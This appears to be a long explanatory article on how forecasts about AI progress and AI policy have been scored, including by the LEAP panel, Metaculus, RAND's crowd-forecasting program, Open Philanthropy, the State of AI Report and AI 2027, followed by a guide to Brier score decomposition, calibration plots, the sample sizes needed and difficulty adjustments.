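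Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on LEAP, assumed that Clay's prize rules would decide the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that they require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Under those rules a proof from 2026 cannot count by the end of 2027. Mayland gave a 2% chance for that date because of the wait, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The Brier scores for 2027 depend almost entirely on which reading the institute adopts:

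| Forecast for the end of 2027 | If a proof is enough | If Clay's prize rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

Mayland's 2% forecast is either nearly perfect or nearly the worst possible. He suspected that the two-year rule had also lowered other people's forecasts for 2030, which had medians of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Both medians mix beliefs about AI's mathematical ability with beliefs about a prize committee's timetable, so the 0.1-point difference between them is meaningless.

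Metaculus asked a stricter question in *When will AI solve a Millennium problem* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Before the proofs, the crowd's median date was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030, but only 17 people had contributed. The Riemann proof would probably not count even after publication, because Alpöge guided the search, but the Navier-Stokes result might.

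### Forecasts that settle early

AI has also improved faster on programming tests than LEAP's panel expected. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

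That jump was smaller than it looks. A reader commented on the institute's post that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. Each problem was worth 6.7 percentage points, so no model could have scored exactly 14%, and forecasts of 14% and 17% differed by less than one problem.

In spring 2026, LEAP participants forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software tasks, in hours of human expert work, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for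 Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

This doesn't prove that the panel is always too cautious, because on such questions a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as AI reaches the milestone, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. For example, LEAP's experts predicted that AI-discovered drugs would account for 1.6% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2027. If the true figure is zero, nobody will be able to confirm that until the year is over.

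Personal forecasts have the same problem. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked ten predictions for the year in August and found that one made with 80% confidence, that AI would not play video games as well as a ten-year-old, had already proved wrong. An August check can catch predictions that AI has already disproved, but not those that AI will fail to meet by December. The AI Digest survey avoids this bias because all its questions ended on the same date, and its errors went in both directions. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have repeated the survey for 2026, with questions about test scores, revenue and public opinion (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*).

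### Questions about laws and governments

Almost everything in this record concerns what AI can do, how much money it earns or how companies rate it. AI policy writers more often need to know whether a legislature will pass a law or a government will restrict exports. None of the 11 questions in the AI Digest survey was about a government. The settled questions from the 2022 tournament covered subjects like test scores, energy technology and weapons, and the institute's summary includes no result for AI laws.

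Metaculus asks about laws and export bans, and it included both subjects when it analyzed its AI questions. But it published a single score for all the yes-or-no questions, so a reader can't tell whether the crowd was better at predicting legislation or technology. A 2026 Metaculus tournament included a question on whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, and the answer was "yes", according to *FutureEval spring results*. It was one of 297 questions on subjects ranging from elections to sports. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked which of four futures is most likely for China's access to foreign chips and chipmaking equipment, which could depend heavily on export controls, but it published no accuracy scores with the question.

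Skill at forecasting AI's abilities may not carry over to forecasting AI policy. Test scores often follow a trend that a forecaster can extend, while a new export rule may depend on a few officials and have no close precedent. Epoch AI thinks its survey's respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. The respondents also expected more than three times as much public concern about technology as there was, and anyone who used that expectation to predict new AI laws would probably have predicted too many.

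Faster AI progress could lead governments to act sooner or leave them further behind, so it wouldn't make sense to raise forecasts about AI laws just because forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Measuring how well people forecast AI policy would require scoring a large set of policy questions separately. If scores varied as much as before, it would take about 100 independent questions to tell an average Brier score of 0.21 from 0.25 with reasonable confidence. Policy questions are rarely independent, since one election or bill can settle several at once.

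## What do the records of think tanks and AI policy reports show?

The longest-running attempt to forecast AI policy questions and score the answers began in 2020 as Foretell, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. Its successor, INFER, started at the University of Maryland in 2022 with seed money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and joined the think tank RAND in February 2024 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). In May 2025, RAND still aimed to make it the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The program resolved the question *How much net income will ASML report in Q1 2026?* (2026) in April 2026 and later closed, with no reason given in RAND's farewell notice.

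Over seven seasons, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts for the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has archived 298 scored questions with their outcomes and the history of the crowd's forecast on each. The archive gives no overall score for the crowd's accuracy, though it should contain enough data to calculate one. It ranks people by relative Brier score, which compares each forecaster with the crowd, so someone can top the ranking even if the whole crowd did badly. According to *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024), fifty selected "Pro" forecasters consistently beat the crowd that year. This shows that some people forecast better than others, but not whether either group beat the base rate. The rankings by subject are even weaker evidence. On the program's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard in autumn 2024, seven of the top ten people had forecast only one question.

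Foretell published one comparison with a baseline. CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* covers the first 16 settled questions about quantities with a past trend. On a standardized scale, the crowd's average error was 0.34, against 0.56 for a projection of the trend. But the crowd did better on only half of the questions, so it must have been much more accurate on a few. Sixteen questions from one unusual period can't show how often such large differences would happen again.

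### Four questions from the archive

The archive lets readers score individual questions. One way to score a question with several possible answers is to add up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every answer, then halve the total so that it runs from 0 to 1. In *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020), the crowd gave the correct range a 44% chance. On the program's AI questions, it gave 73% to a correct "yes" about high-impact AI publications, 21% to the correct answer about AI skills rankings (2022) and 9% to the correct answer about diversity in the AI field (2022). The last column shows the score for a forecast that gives every answer the same chance.

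| Question | Chance given to what happened | Crowd's score | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI publications | 73% | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| China's share of chip-equipment revenue | 44% | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| AI skills ranking | 21% | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Diversity in the AI field | 9% | 0.53 | 0.40 |

The crowd's forecasts scored 0.33 on average, and giving every outcome an equal chance scored 0.36. These four questions, out of 298, were not chosen at random and are too few to support a conclusion about the program. Someone could score the whole archive the same way in a few days and separate the AI and chip questions from the rest.

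The questions about Taiwan need careful treatment. The crowd's final forecast in *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* was 0%, and there was no attack. In an earlier round of *Will China seize control of any Taiwanese-occupied feature* (2022), the final forecast was 6%. Both forecasts have excellent Brier scores, but someone who knew nothing about China and always answered "no" would also have scored well.

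### Scenarios for 2025

CSET first used crowd forecasting on a large scale to find out which of several futures was coming. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three possible worlds in 2025. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", US-China tensions have risen and the AI industry has boomed, with deep divisions between the industry and the Department of Defense. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions have risen, the economy has worsened and AI companies depend more on defense money. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions have eased and the industry has flourished with a remote, global workforce.

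Page and colleagues broke each scenario into trends that would come before it, and each trend into quantities that can be counted, because a question like "Which of these worlds will we live in?" can't be settled without a lot of argument. They then measured how far the crowd's forecasts departed from the past trend. For example, the crowd expected $142 billion less US-China trade in 2021 than the trend implied. Dividing that by the width of the trend's 95% confidence interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9. The departure for US-China tensions, the average of four such figures, was 0.6. Page and colleagues noted that different weights would have made it 0.8, so the decimal depends on the weights as well as the crowd's forecasts.

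They concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. Their own numbers don't lead there by themselves. Suppose we add up the departures that favor each scenario and subtract those that count against it:

| Scenario | Total |
|---|---|
| Virtually Integrated | 4.3 |
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | 1.0 |
| Domestic & Securitized | −4.3 |

Adding up the departures puts the scenario that Page and colleagues ranked last in first place, because the crowd expected a huge rise in remote software jobs, a departure of 5.2. They chose not to calculate such totals, which they said would magnify errors in the choice of measures. That was sensible, since a single figure from the first year of the pandemic would have decided the ranking. But it means that their ranking came from the analysts' judgment and the numbers only illustrated it.

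The judgment was fairly good. By 2025 the AI industry was booming and Americans were more hostile to China than in 2020, so "Tense Economic-Security Balance" fits best, although it is debatable whether the divisions with the Pentagon were "deep" by then. However, two scenarios picked at random from the three would have had a two-in-three chance of including the right one. Page and colleagues gave no probabilities for the scenarios, so their judgment can't be scored.

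Some of the forecasts underneath did much worse:

- The trend pointed to $622 billion of US-China trade in 2020, and the crowd's forecast in the brief was $491 billion. The actual figure was $560.1 billion, according to *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2021), so the crowd missed by $69 billion and the trend by $62 billion. The crowd's later average of $506 billion was slightly better than the trend.
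- The crowd expected the Department of Defense to spend $94.6 million on AI grants from July to September 2020. It spent $41.3 million, as *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021) records.
- In CSET's *Forecasting the Election's Effect on American Opinion of China*, the crowd expected the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China to fall from about 73% to 68% in 2022 if Joe Biden won. He won, and Pew Research Center found 83% in March 2023. The share was still 77% in 2025.

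A scenario can turn out roughly right even when the figures that supported it are wrong, so its success is no reason to trust those figures.

### Predictions attached to grants

Open Philanthropy has published a record of its staff's probability forecasts, though not about policy. When staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions to the write-up, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will have staff in at least two other European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers 743 predictions that staff had marked true or false, with an average Brier score of 0.217. About half of the predictions came true, so always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.25.

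| Stated chance (upper limit included) | Predictions | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Prieto's main warning was about overconfidence in predictions given a chance above 90%. Only eight predictions fall in that group, and five of them came true. By Prieto's method, the true rate probably lies between 35% and 83%. Staff do seem to have been overconfident there, but eight predictions are too few to show by how much, and they did not have this problem in the group just below.

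The middle of the table matters more for false precision. Predictions given a 50–60% chance came true 64% of the time, and those given a 70–80% chance came true only 69% of the time. With groups of this size, that five-point gap could easily be luck. A manager who preferred one grant because its key prediction had an 80% chance rather than 60% would have relied on a distinction that the record doesn't support.

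The staff may have needed only about four levels of probability. Prieto put their discrimination at 0.037, on a scale where 0 means no better than the base rate and 0.25 is perfect. Merging the ten groups into four (up to 30%, 30–50%, 50–80% and above 80%) lowers the figure to 0.035, a loss of about 5%. That is about what chance would produce if the finer distinctions held no information. Choosing the groups after seeing the results makes them look better, so it would take new predictions to confirm this. But four is close to the number of levels that ordinary forecasters could usefully distinguish in the Good Judgment tournaments.

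Prieto reports a possible explanation from a colleague, Luke Muehlhauser, that good calibration may need only training and an awareness of one's own limits, while discrimination takes research, and staff usually spend seconds or minutes on a prediction. Prieto wasn't sure more work would be worth it. Predictions with long deadlines were about as accurate as those with short ones. But staff chose their own questions and may have avoided long-range ones that looked hopeless, so the distant future may still be harder to predict.

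### Hits and misses

The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research, business and politics, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, its authors grade each one as a hit, partial hit or miss and give a short reason. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

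The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because the predictions have no stated probabilities to compare it with. If the authors thought each prediction had an even chance, they were almost perfectly calibrated. If they thought each had a 70% chance, and we count partly correct predictions as misses, their Brier score would be 0.30, worse than always saying 50%. The authors note that many of their predictions were about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. For events that happen one time in ten, a 48% hit rate would be excellent. A hit rate alone can't test the calibration or precision of a forecaster's probabilities, and it measures skill only if we know how often such events happen anyway.

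Splitting a sample of this size by subject also leaves very few predictions in each group. The authors concluded in July 2026 that they were better at predicting technology and the people who build it than dealmakers and governments. With half credit, they scored only 38% on geopolitics, but on just four predictions. They scored 67% on policy, above their 63% on research. Their ten predictions on policy and geopolitics together scored 55%, compared with 59% for all predictions graded by then. The record therefore gives no good reason to think that they predict governments worse than they predict AI.

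The misses also show what kind of error the authors make. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. They graded that prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls. The prediction was useful to readers who cared about the direction of policy, but not to those who had to act within the year. A probability for each of several dates would have helped both groups.

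### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent (far more capable than people) during 2027. It includes figures for how AI would develop along the way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by the same authors, estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace.

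That percentage combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-Bench Verified, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it reached only 74.5%.

The total also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the authors consider less informative than measures of what AI can do, so they averaged within each category first and got between 58% and 66%. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Their reason seems sound, and their method gave a less flattering result than either alternative.

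At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid 2029. At 84%, it would run from roughly spring 2027 to mid 2028, ending about a year earlier. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved their own dates to between mid 2028 and mid 2030.

The forecasters weren't sure which prediction to grade for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. That length grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they had published. The graph contained an error, but it was what readers saw in 2025.

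Unlike a Brier score, a pace ratio shows the direction and rough size of a mistake, and the authors used it to revise their dates. It can't show whether their original uncertainty was appropriate. If two forecasters had published this scenario, one thinking there was a 30% chance that AI would keep up with it and the other 95%, both would get a ratio of 65%, though the result should count far more against the second.

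### What specialists managed over 25 years

Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project gives some idea of how well experts do on slower political questions. Its forecasts mostly covered one to five years ahead, and experts had trouble beating the base rate on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. AI policy reports most often try to predict policy changes.

He also asked a few questions with much longer deadlines. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, from 1997 only, which borders would change. The forecasts ran 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The table sets their Brier scores beside Open Philanthropy's. Raw scores would mislead because rare events are easy to score well on, so the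 last column shows how much each group improved on always stating the base rate.

| Forecasters | Brier score | Always stating the base rate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy staff | 0.217 | 0.250 | 13% |
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.078 | 56% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 25% |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.128 | 24% |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.128 | 28% |

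Specialists on nuclear weapons did very well without raising the alarm everywhere. When they put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists on borders had no advantage. Readers can therefore infer little from an expert's title until someone has checked whether expertise helps on that kind of question, and nobody has done that for AI laws or export controls.

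The evidence is thin even for nuclear weapons, since it comes from 15 specialists and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, whereas AI policy in the 2020s has moved quickly.

The study also recorded forecasts with too little precision for rare disasters. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten points and had to round anything below 5% to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Someone who thought a country had a 4% chance of going nuclear gave the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. The rounding made little difference to Brier scores but a large difference to logarithmic scores.

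### Correcting a known bias

An institution can use its own scored record to correct its forecasts, but it can't rely on another institution's correction. Open Philanthropy's staff should lower their predictions above 90%, while the underconfident Canadian intelligence analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study should move their predictions further from 50%.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who survey experts about American democracy, publishes corrected forecasts next to the originals. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast for each of six events, then a second figure adjusted for pessimism. The "AI forecasts" in the title come from AI systems that answered the same questions. In a simple version of such an adjustment, if events that experts gave a 40% chance had happened only 20% of the time, a new 40% forecast would become 20%.

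Adjusting expert forecasts for bias works only as long as the bias stays the same. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, it ran in opposite directions for AI and carbon capture. Publishing both the original and adjusted figures, as Bright Line Watch does, at least lets readers see how much of the final number comes from the experts and how much from the adjustment. The group also keeps settled and cancelled questions visible, which makes the embarrassing ones harder to forget.

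### Grading one's own work

Open Philanthropy, the State of AI Report and the AI Futures Project all graded their own forecasts. They deserve credit for this, since most organizations publish no grades, but they could have graded generously. Counting every partial hit in the State of AI Report as a full hit raises its hit rate from 48% to 67%. For the 2025 predictions alone, which had two hits and five partial hits, the rate rises from 20% to 70%. The report gives a reason for every grade, so a skeptical reader can redo the count.

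At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a prediction usually also decided whether it had come true. Prieto acknowledged that staff might unintentionally pick easy questions or settle unclear cases in their own favor. Missing grades could be an even bigger problem. Another 487 predictions were past their deadline but ungraded, mostly because staff wait until a grant comes up for renewal. If those predictions had an average Brier score of 0.30, the combined score would be 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. There is no particular reason to think they were that bad, but grants that come up for renewal have probably gone better than others, so the graded predictions are unlikely to be a fair sample.

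An organization that privately checks its forecasting record and finds it poor can choose not to publish it, so the published records are probably better than the typical one.

### Think tanks that publish no scores

Apart from the program that ended at RAND, no think tank seems to publish dated probabilities on AI, chips or Taiwan and then score them year after year. Most of what they do publish can't be scored. Lin, Hart and colleagues surveyed experts on Taiwan for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and reported that 80% thought a blockade with heavy use of force was likely if China wanted to force immediate unification. The 80% is the share of experts who held that view, not the probability of such a blockade. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a Conflict over Taiwan Drawing Near?* reviews many forecasts and scenarios, and concludes that some form of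 blockade is the most likely use of force, but gives no number for that conclusion.

RAND researchers asked both a workshop of experts and a crowd of forecasters whether China would be able to make advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, by 2026 and by 2030. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), the experts were slightly more accurate. RAND published the comparison in May 2026, when the 2030 deadline was still years away, so it is very weak evidence about which method is better.

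Think tanks have some good reasons for not scoring their forecasts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that earlier government forecasting tournaments chose questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of policy relevance. CSET found that policymakers often want answers to big questions that nobody can forecast directly. Lack of interest is also a reason. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* found little evidence that foresight methods such as scenario planning work, and criticizes the field for showing little interest in finding out.

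When a think tank analyst publishes a 35% chance of a new chip ban, there is no record to show whether events the analyst rates at 35% happen less often than those rated at 50%, or whether the analyst's forecasts are more accurate than the base rate. This doesn't mean the forecasts are bad, and think tank analysts may well know more about export controls than the volunteers in any tournament.

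## How can forecasts be scored once the outcomes are known?

An outsider can score a think tank analyst's forecasts without knowing how the analyst arrived at them. The Brier score depends only on the stated probability and the outcome, so a 35% chance of a chip ban gets the same score whether it came from a detailed model or a hunch. The outsider needs clear resolution criteria, a fair baseline and a large number of settled forecasts. The last is the hardest to get, because judging the second digit of a probability takes more settled forecasts than most institutions will ever produce.

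### Three parts of a Brier score

A Brier score on its own doesn't show what is wrong with a poor record. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty

To calculate calibration error and discrimination, an auditor groups forecasts by stated probability and finds the share of events in each group that happened. Calibration error is the average squared gap between that share and the stated probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate for the whole set. Both averages weight each group by its size. Outcome uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the base rate. It equals the Brier score a forecaster would get by assigning the base rate to every event, which is 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.09 when one in ten does.

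Forecasters cannot control outcome uncertainty once they have chosen their questions. They beat the base rate only if their discrimination exceeds their calibration error.

The skill score expresses the result as a share of what the baseline left to gain:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

Perfect forecasts have a skill score of 1, forecasts no better than the baseline have 0, and worse ones have a negative score.

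### Forty forecasts from an invented report

Suppose a report on AI policy contained 40 forecasts, ten each at 85%, 65%, 35% and 15%. Eighteen of the events happened, so the base rate is 45%.

| Stated chance | Events that happened | Squared gap from stated chance | Squared gap from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 7 of 10 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 |
| 65% | 5 of 10 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 |
| 35% | 3 of 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
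| 15% | 3 of 10 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Average | 18 of 40 | 0.0175 | 0.0275 |

The Brier score is 0.0175 − 0.0275 + 0.2475 = 0.2375. Giving every event a 45% chance would have scored 0.2475, so the skill score is 0.04, a 4% improvement. The report separated likelier events from less likely ones, but lost most of that advantage by overstating the differences in probability. Forecasts of 70%, 50%, 30% and 30% would have scored 0.22, an 11% improvement, but nobody could have known those figures in advance.

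The four numbers can be replaced with two words, "likely" for everything above 50% and "unlikely" for the rest, scored as 75% and 25%. Twelve of the 20 "likely" events happened, and six of the 20 "unlikely" ones. Calibration error falls to 0.0125 and discrimination falls by the same amount, to 0.0225, so the Brier score is still 0.2375. The finer numbers did not improve the score here. This is a small version of the rounding test that Friedman and colleagues ran on the Good Judgment forecasts.

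The two-word version lost 0.005 of discrimination, all of it from the difference between seven events in ten and five in ten. Chance could easily produce a difference that large. Splitting a record into more groups increases the discrimination that appears by chance. Shuffling the 40 outcomes at random would still leave an average discrimination of 0.019 with four groups and 0.006 with two.

Forty forecasts are also too few to show that the report had any skill. It beat the base rate by 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.04. If one of the seven successful 85% forecasts had failed, the report would have scored 0.255, worse than the new base rate's 0.244.

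The choice of baseline matters as much. The forecasters couldn't know in advance that 45% of the events would happen, so using that rate as the baseline relies on hindsight. Suppose that 30% of similar events had happened in earlier years. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.27, and the report's forecasts would show a gain of 12% instead of 4%. An auditor should therefore choose the baseline before calculating any scores, and use only information that the forecasters could have had.

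### Calibration plots

A calibration plot shows each group of forecasts as a point, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. Points for perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The invented report's forecasts would look badly overconfident, since only 70% of the events given an 85% probability happened, while 30% of those given a 15% probability did.

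All four stated probabilities fall inside the 95% uncertainty bands around the observed shares, so chance could explain the gaps. With ten events in a group, the band runs from about 40% to 89% around a share of 70%, from 24% to 76% around 50%, and from 11% to 60% around 30%. If each event in the top group had an 85% chance, seven or fewer of the ten would still happen 18% of the time. An auditor would need about 385 forecasts in a single group to narrow its band to five points either side of 50%.

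Very large records have narrow bands, but they can hide errors that differ by subject. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million settled questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but those on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased. A good overall plot therefore doesn't show that a platform's forecasts about AI laws are well calibrated.

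A plot also says little about discrimination, because someone who always stated the base rate would have a single point exactly on the diagonal.

### How many forecasts an auditor needs

The Brier score can be used to calculate how many forecasts are needed to detect an error. Suppose an event has a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% and scores 0.25 whatever happens. A second forecaster, who is too high by d, scores (0.5 − d)² if the event happens, which is better than 0.25 by d − d². If it doesn't happen, the second forecaster scores (0.5 + d)², which is worse than 0.25 by d + d². The two outcomes are equally likely, so the second forecaster's score is worse by d² on average, with a standard deviation of d.

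For a 10-point error, the average loss is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the variation due to luck on a single question is ten times as large as the effect the auditor is looking for.

Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average loss is d/√n, so the expected loss is d√n standard errors. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the average loss is significant if it is at least 1.64 standard errors. For it to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the expected loss must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, which gives d√n = 2.49, or n = 6.2/d².

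| Size of the error | Independent forecasts needed | Time needed at 20 forecasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 155 | 8 years |
| 10 points | 620 | 31 years |
| 5 points | 2,500 | 125 years |
| 1 point | 62,000 | 3,100 years |

With the invented report's 40 forecasts, the test would reliably detect only errors of about 39 percentage points or more, such as giving heads an 89% chance on a fair coin toss.

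*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) gives an example that fits this formula. On 100 questions with a true chance of 50%, a forecaster who randomly says 40% or 60% has around a 15% chance of beating someone who always says 50%. Errors are easier to detect when the true chance is further from 50%, because the outcomes vary less. Detecting a 5-point error takes about 890 forecasts at a true chance of 10%, compared with 2,500 at 50%, though very rare events raise other problems.

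Luck matters even more when an auditor picks the winner from a crowd. Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the best never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate ones repeatedly erred in the right direction by chance. When Aldous made every contestant less accurate, the better ones won more often. The simulation assumed that contestants' errors were independent, but real forecasters who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes. The result is still a good reason not to trust a forecaster just because they came first.

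### Questions that settle together

These sample sizes assume independent questions, but one election can settle several questions about AI policy. Someone who misjudges which party will control Congress may be wrong about a licensing bill, a federal law that overrides state AI laws and an agency's budget for testing models.

If n questions come in groups of m, and the differences between two forecasters' scores have a correlation of r within each group, the effective number of questions is n/(1 + (m − 1)r). With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, an auditor needs three times as many forecasts as with independent questions, or about 1,860 to detect a 10-point error. An auditor can guard against this correlation by averaging the scores within each group and treating each group as one observation.

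The day after the 2026 midterm elections, Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, published *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). It reports an average Brier score across 16 races of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, assuming that Mary Peltola won in Alaska. About 0.012 of the 0.015 difference came from four races that Democrats won after superforecasters had given them better chances than Polymarket had: Iowa (52% against 43%), Ohio (85% against 74%), Michigan (84% against 75%) and Kansas (55% against 53%). The superforecasters may have judged each state well, or they may have made a single correct judgment about the national mood. If Republicans had won those four states, Polymarket would have had the better score overall.

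### Comparing forecasts made at different times

Forecasters can also improve their scores by waiting. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues point out in *Individual foresight* (2025) that an ordinary Brier score averages a person's errors from their first forecast onwards, so someone who joins late, when more is known, has an advantage. Some tournaments fill in the missing days with the group's average forecast, but latecomers still benefit because the group also improves over time.

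Questions get easier to forecast as the deadline approaches, so Schuler and colleagues propose a score that gives more weight to errors made close to it. They tested it on 414,168 scores from a four-year geopolitical tournament and found that it ranked forecasters differently from the ordinary Brier score. On their measure, training and teamwork may not have helped, although earlier research had suggested that both did. An auditor of published reports can usually avoid the timing problem by comparing forecasts made on the same day, rather than comparing a think tank's forecast from January with a market price from June.

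### When forecasters answer different questions

Comparing two institutes' raw scores is unfair if one forecast whether the EU would delay parts of its AI Act and the other forecast something nearly certain. The cleanest solution is to average the difference between their scores on the questions that both answered. Metaculus does this when it compares AI systems with its best human forecasters.

If the forecasters answered no questions in common, the auditor has to estimate how hard each question was. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) adapts a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The model estimates each forecaster's expertise while allowing for how hard each event was to predict and how well the event separated good forecasters from poor ones.

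ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a simpler adjustment. Its questions are about events that have not yet happened, so no AI system could have learned the answers in training (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls this the ideal way to test forecasters, but notes how long it takes. Each round now has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions about regularly published figures, such as whether riots in the Philippines will rise above their recent average. The other half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030.

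ForecastBench measures a market question's difficulty by the Brier score of the market price. Suppose one forecaster averages 0.10 on questions where the price scored 0.08, and another averages 0.18 where it scored 0.20. The first has the better raw score but did 0.02 worse than the market, while the second did 0.02 better. Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench fits a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's ability and a question's difficulty. If the same AI systems did worse on one set of questions than on another, the model gives the first set a higher difficulty estimate.

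The adjustment depends on forecasters who answered questions from more than one set. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, acknowledge that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, who had answered theirs in July 2024. The two could be compared only through other AI models.

The adjustment also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 settled market forecasts, found that when the market's Brier score on a question was one point worse, the average forecaster's was only about two-thirds of a point worse. Someone who answered mostly hard questions would therefore look better than they were. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions barely changed their lead over the market, which moved from 0.0173 to 0.0179. Dominus reports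 that in the institute's own simulations, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. The method is much better than no adjustment, but it can't support distinctions between forecasters with similar scores.

The scoring scale can also create false precision. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began converting scores to a "Brier Index", on which a perfect forecaster gets 100% and one who always says 50% gets 50%. The index is one minus the square root of the adjusted Brier score. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* shows that this conversion alone moved the projected date at which AI would match superforecasters from March to May 2027, because a straight trend on one scale is a curve on the other. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions then fell from 80.3 to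 75.6 in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the index depends on the average difficulty of the question pool, which had become harder.

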